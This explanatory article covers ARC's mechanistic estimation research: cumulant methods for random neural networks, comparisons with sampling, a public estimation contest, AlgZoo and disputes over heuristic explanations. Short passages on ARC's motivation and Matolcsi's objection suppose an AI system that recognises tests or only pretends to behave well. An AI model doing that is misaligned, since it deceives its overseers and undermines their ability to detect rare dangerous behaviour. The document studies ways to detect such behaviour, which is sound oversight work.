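The n terms have size about $n^{-3/2}$ and unrelated signs, so their sum is of order 1/n. If all the weights had the same sign, it would be of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. To first order, a third cumulant of $\kappa_3$ changes the neuron's average output by $-\kappa_3\,\mu\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)/(6\sigma^3)$. At width 256 the sum is typically about 0.04, which changes the mean of 0.97 by roughly 0.001. Sampling would need around 860,000 inputs to reach that accuracy.

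Fourth cumulants involve $w_j^4$, which is always positive, so the signs of the weights no longer produce cancellation. Each of the n terms has size $1/n^2$, so their sum is of order $1/n$, as large as the third cumulant. So when the highest order K in the calculation is odd, the method also tracks one number from the next order, a total over the terms in which neurons appear in pairs. For K = 1, this number is the sum of the variances.

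When Wu and colleagues repeated the calculation without this extra number or the separate treatment of repeated neurons, the error stopped falling with width.

### Cost and accuracy

At fixed depth, the mean squared error of the full method is of order $1/n^K$. The basic version takes about $n^{K+1}$ steps, but for $K \ge 3$, storing the cumulants in a more compact, factorised form reduces this to about $n^K$. One run of the network takes about $n^2$ steps, so we can compare each version with sampling that uses the same number of steps. The table ignores constant factors.

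| Highest order K | What the method carries forward | Steps | Mean squared error | Error of sampling at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means and the total variance | $n^2$ | $1/n$ | 1 |
| 2 | Means and covariances | $n^3$ | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ |
| 3, factorised | Third cumulants as well | $n^3$ | $1/n^3$ | $1/n$ |
| 4, factorised | Fourth cumulants as well | $n^4$ | $1/n^4$ | $1/n^2$ |

K has to be a whole number, so reaching an accuracy between two rows takes as much computation as the next row down. Even with this rounding, by the theorem, the factorised method reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling needs $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers and for $\varepsilon^2$ of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, as long as $\varepsilon$ shrinks no faster than some power of $1/n$. The proof covers polynomial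 activation functions. Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to ReLU, which they used in their main experiments.

The theorem is proved, but it concerns the average error over random networks. It gives no guarantee for any one network, so the estimate for a particular set of weights has the same status as other typical-case results.

### Measured results by width and depth

Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with averages over about 17 billion sampled inputs, for widths from 4 to 256 and up to 12 hidden layers. At width 256, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

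These comparisons count arithmetic operations. But the method often takes longer to run than sampling, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

The method's main weakness is that its error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements roughly fit this. In their measurements, sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow, deep networks, including more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

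The method's advantage is largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to one that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They compared third-order estimates with sampling that used about the same amount of computation, which allowed N = 5,695 samples. For an event with probability p, sampling has a typical relative error of $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so once p falls below 1/N, guessing zero is more accurate. At p = 1/(100N), or about 1 in 570,000, sampling has a relative error of about 1,000%, while the new method's error was below 30%. The new method remained more accurate than all the alternatives they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

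ARC is interested in this problem because a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in any test, and a capable AI system might recognise the tests. If a program could estimate the probability of such behaviour from the weights, developers could train the system to reduce that estimate.

In a very small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using their estimate of the average error in place of sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the smaller network's weights stop being random as soon as it starts to learn.

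### The matching sampling principle

ARC expects these results to generalise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced the matching sampling principle in 2025. This is roughly the conjecture that a "mechanistic" estimate can do at least as well as random sampling, for any kind of network and any computing budget. The estimate should need only the weights when they are random, but for other networks it may also use advice, meaning extra data that describes their structure.

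The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles behaviour we have checked. ARC illustrates this with the Liouville function, which is +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 otherwise. Suppose we want the function's average over the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion.

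A sampler checks m random numbers and divides the sum of their values by m, with a typical error of $1/\sqrt{m}$. A mechanistic estimator presumes that the two signs are equally common and unrelated, so it starts with an estimate of zero. After checking m numbers, it divides the sum of their values by $2^{30}$ instead of m, because it treats the checked values as uninformative about the rest. If the presumption is right, the initial estimate of zero already has an error of only about $2^{-15}$, or 0.00003. A sampler would need to check about a billion numbers to match that.

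But if the function had an unexplained bias of 1%, sampling would reveal it after a few tens of thousands of numbers, while this estimator would keep giving an answer near zero. ARC holds that such a bias would have a reason, which we could give the estimator as advice. The presumption holds up well in this example, because the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in Lean in November 2026, implies that the values cancel to within any small power of the square-root rate.

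In an early version of the principle, the advice could contain the answer itself. To close this loophole, ARC requires the same advice to work for many randomly chosen questions about a network, so that the advice has to describe the network's structure.

Wu and colleagues' theorem is the strongest evidence so far, but it applies only to random networks of fixed depth whose width grows. Nobody knows how to match sampling when the depth also grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing. ARC also reports methods that compete with sampling for several other problems involving averages of random products.

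Wu and colleagues further conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it also has access to the process that selected the weights. Their intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. The conjecture, which they call bold, implies, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

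### The public challenge

In 2026 ARC and the company AIcrowd ran a public contest to improve on ARC's method. Contestants submitted programs that estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed computing budget. The rules allowed sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible programs to avoid it.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase, where the networks had width 256 and 32 layers, were mostly variations of sampling. One team spent most of its effort on an analytic estimator that it believed was ahead because it had misread a table of results. Plain sampling was actually 4.4 times better, as the team reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*.

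*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published methods, helps explain this. Small errors in the estimated means neither grew nor shrank from layer to layer, so they accumulated over all 32 layers. Adding third cumulants improved the estimate 46-fold at depth 4 but only 1.3-fold at depth 32. At that depth, the fourth-order version exceeded a machine's 122 gigabytes of memory. Many neurons near ReLU's threshold also switched on and off together, which a calculation that treats neurons separately can't represent.

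Some of the successful programs combined sampling with facts about the network. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without constant terms doubles its output, so the average over the input's length has an exact formula and only the average over directions has to be estimated. Two teams independently chose the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions instead of random ones. Other teams used an analytic estimate for an intermediate layer to correct for chance variation in their samples, which reduced the error by a factor of 2.4 in one case.

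For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with width 1,024 and 16 layers, to give cumulant methods a better chance. This lowered the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured error formula holds, the third-order error should fall by a factor of 512.

*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a cumulant method that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September and scored about 200 times better than sampling. The published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the computing budget, so most of the work went into reducing the computation it needed. The AI model Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

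The entry also relies partly on an empirical fit rather than on deduction alone. 504aldo approximated the fourth cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, fitting one multiplier per layer to eight sample networks, but could not explain why this works. Another contestant tested a related quantity in a different program and found that the relationship nearly disappeared in the deeper layers. The two contestants turned out to be measuring different quantities, and 504aldo corrected the description of the rule.

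The results of the two phases agree with the theory's prediction that cumulant methods win when the width is large enough for the depth. They don't show that such methods can handle depth itself, which the first phase tested and the matching sampling principle requires.

### Trained networks and AlgZoo

These estimates rely on an assumption that training removes. For example, if training gives the important weights the same sign, the terms in the third-cumulant sum above no longer cancel. ARC expects particular high-order cumulants to become important in trained networks, and wants advice that identifies which ones to track. It compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each training step.

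ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, is meant to test that ambition. ARC has spent longest on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. The goal is to beat the estimate of a network's accuracy that one would get by sampling random lists.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, as input. Its answer depends on the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions the answer is always right. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, so the network fails only in a thin wedge where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are almost equal. The wedge covers about $1/(2\pi \times 2^{11})$ of the inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close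 to the measured error rate. This estimate took a handful of operations, compared with the tens of thousands of samples needed to estimate the rate by sampling.

Checking every region becomes impractical as networks get deeper, because the number of regions can grow exponentially. For a 32-parameter network with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched sampling.

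The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC identified the roles of five of its 16 hidden neurons. One of them approximately stores the largest number before the latest one. But most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the errors in these approximate descriptions add up. ARC has not turned this partial understanding into an estimate that matches sampling, and says that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

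A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC proposes adding noise to the network's weights many times and comparing the estimator's average squared error with that of sampling.

### The dispute over heuristic explanations

One objection is that an explanation may be as hard to find as a proof. The 432-parameter network partly supports this, since experienced researchers could examine every weight and still failed to explain it. ARC plans to address the objection by recording structure during training. It has suggested that the advice could be a more structured distribution from which the weights look like a typical random draw, but doubts that this works as stated.

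David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubts that anyone can formalise heuristic arguments in general, thinks it is harder still to decide which facts about a model can go unexplained. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and the network contains no further reason. We have to accept some facts like this without explanation. But if we also accept without explanation that the model behaves well whenever it is asked to, our explanation won't show whether it is only pretending.

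Demanding deeper explanations creates the opposite problem. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search for the best explanation might then use up its time deriving the theory of gravity, which the model never used, before reaching anything relevant to deception.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now treats the data separately from the network. It accepts sampling as a way to learn about the data because nobody has optimised the world to fool us, whereas training may have optimised the network to look good. For example, if inputs are normally distributed with an unknown mean, we can estimate that mean from samples and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. This should be more accurate than averaging the network's outputs on the same samples. ARC says it has spent very little time on this part of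 the problem. For a language model, we would have to learn far more complicated facts from the data than a single mean.

A heuristic estimate can also miss structure, and ARC accepts that its estimators could perform terribly when their assumptions are wrong. It claims only that whenever a heuristic argument fails, a more sophisticated one would account for the failure. No single failure can refute that claim, because someone might still find the better argument. Checking whether an estimator matches sampling on a given network is a more definite test. ARC says that continued failure to find good examples, even in simple models of computation, would be "a huge red flag".
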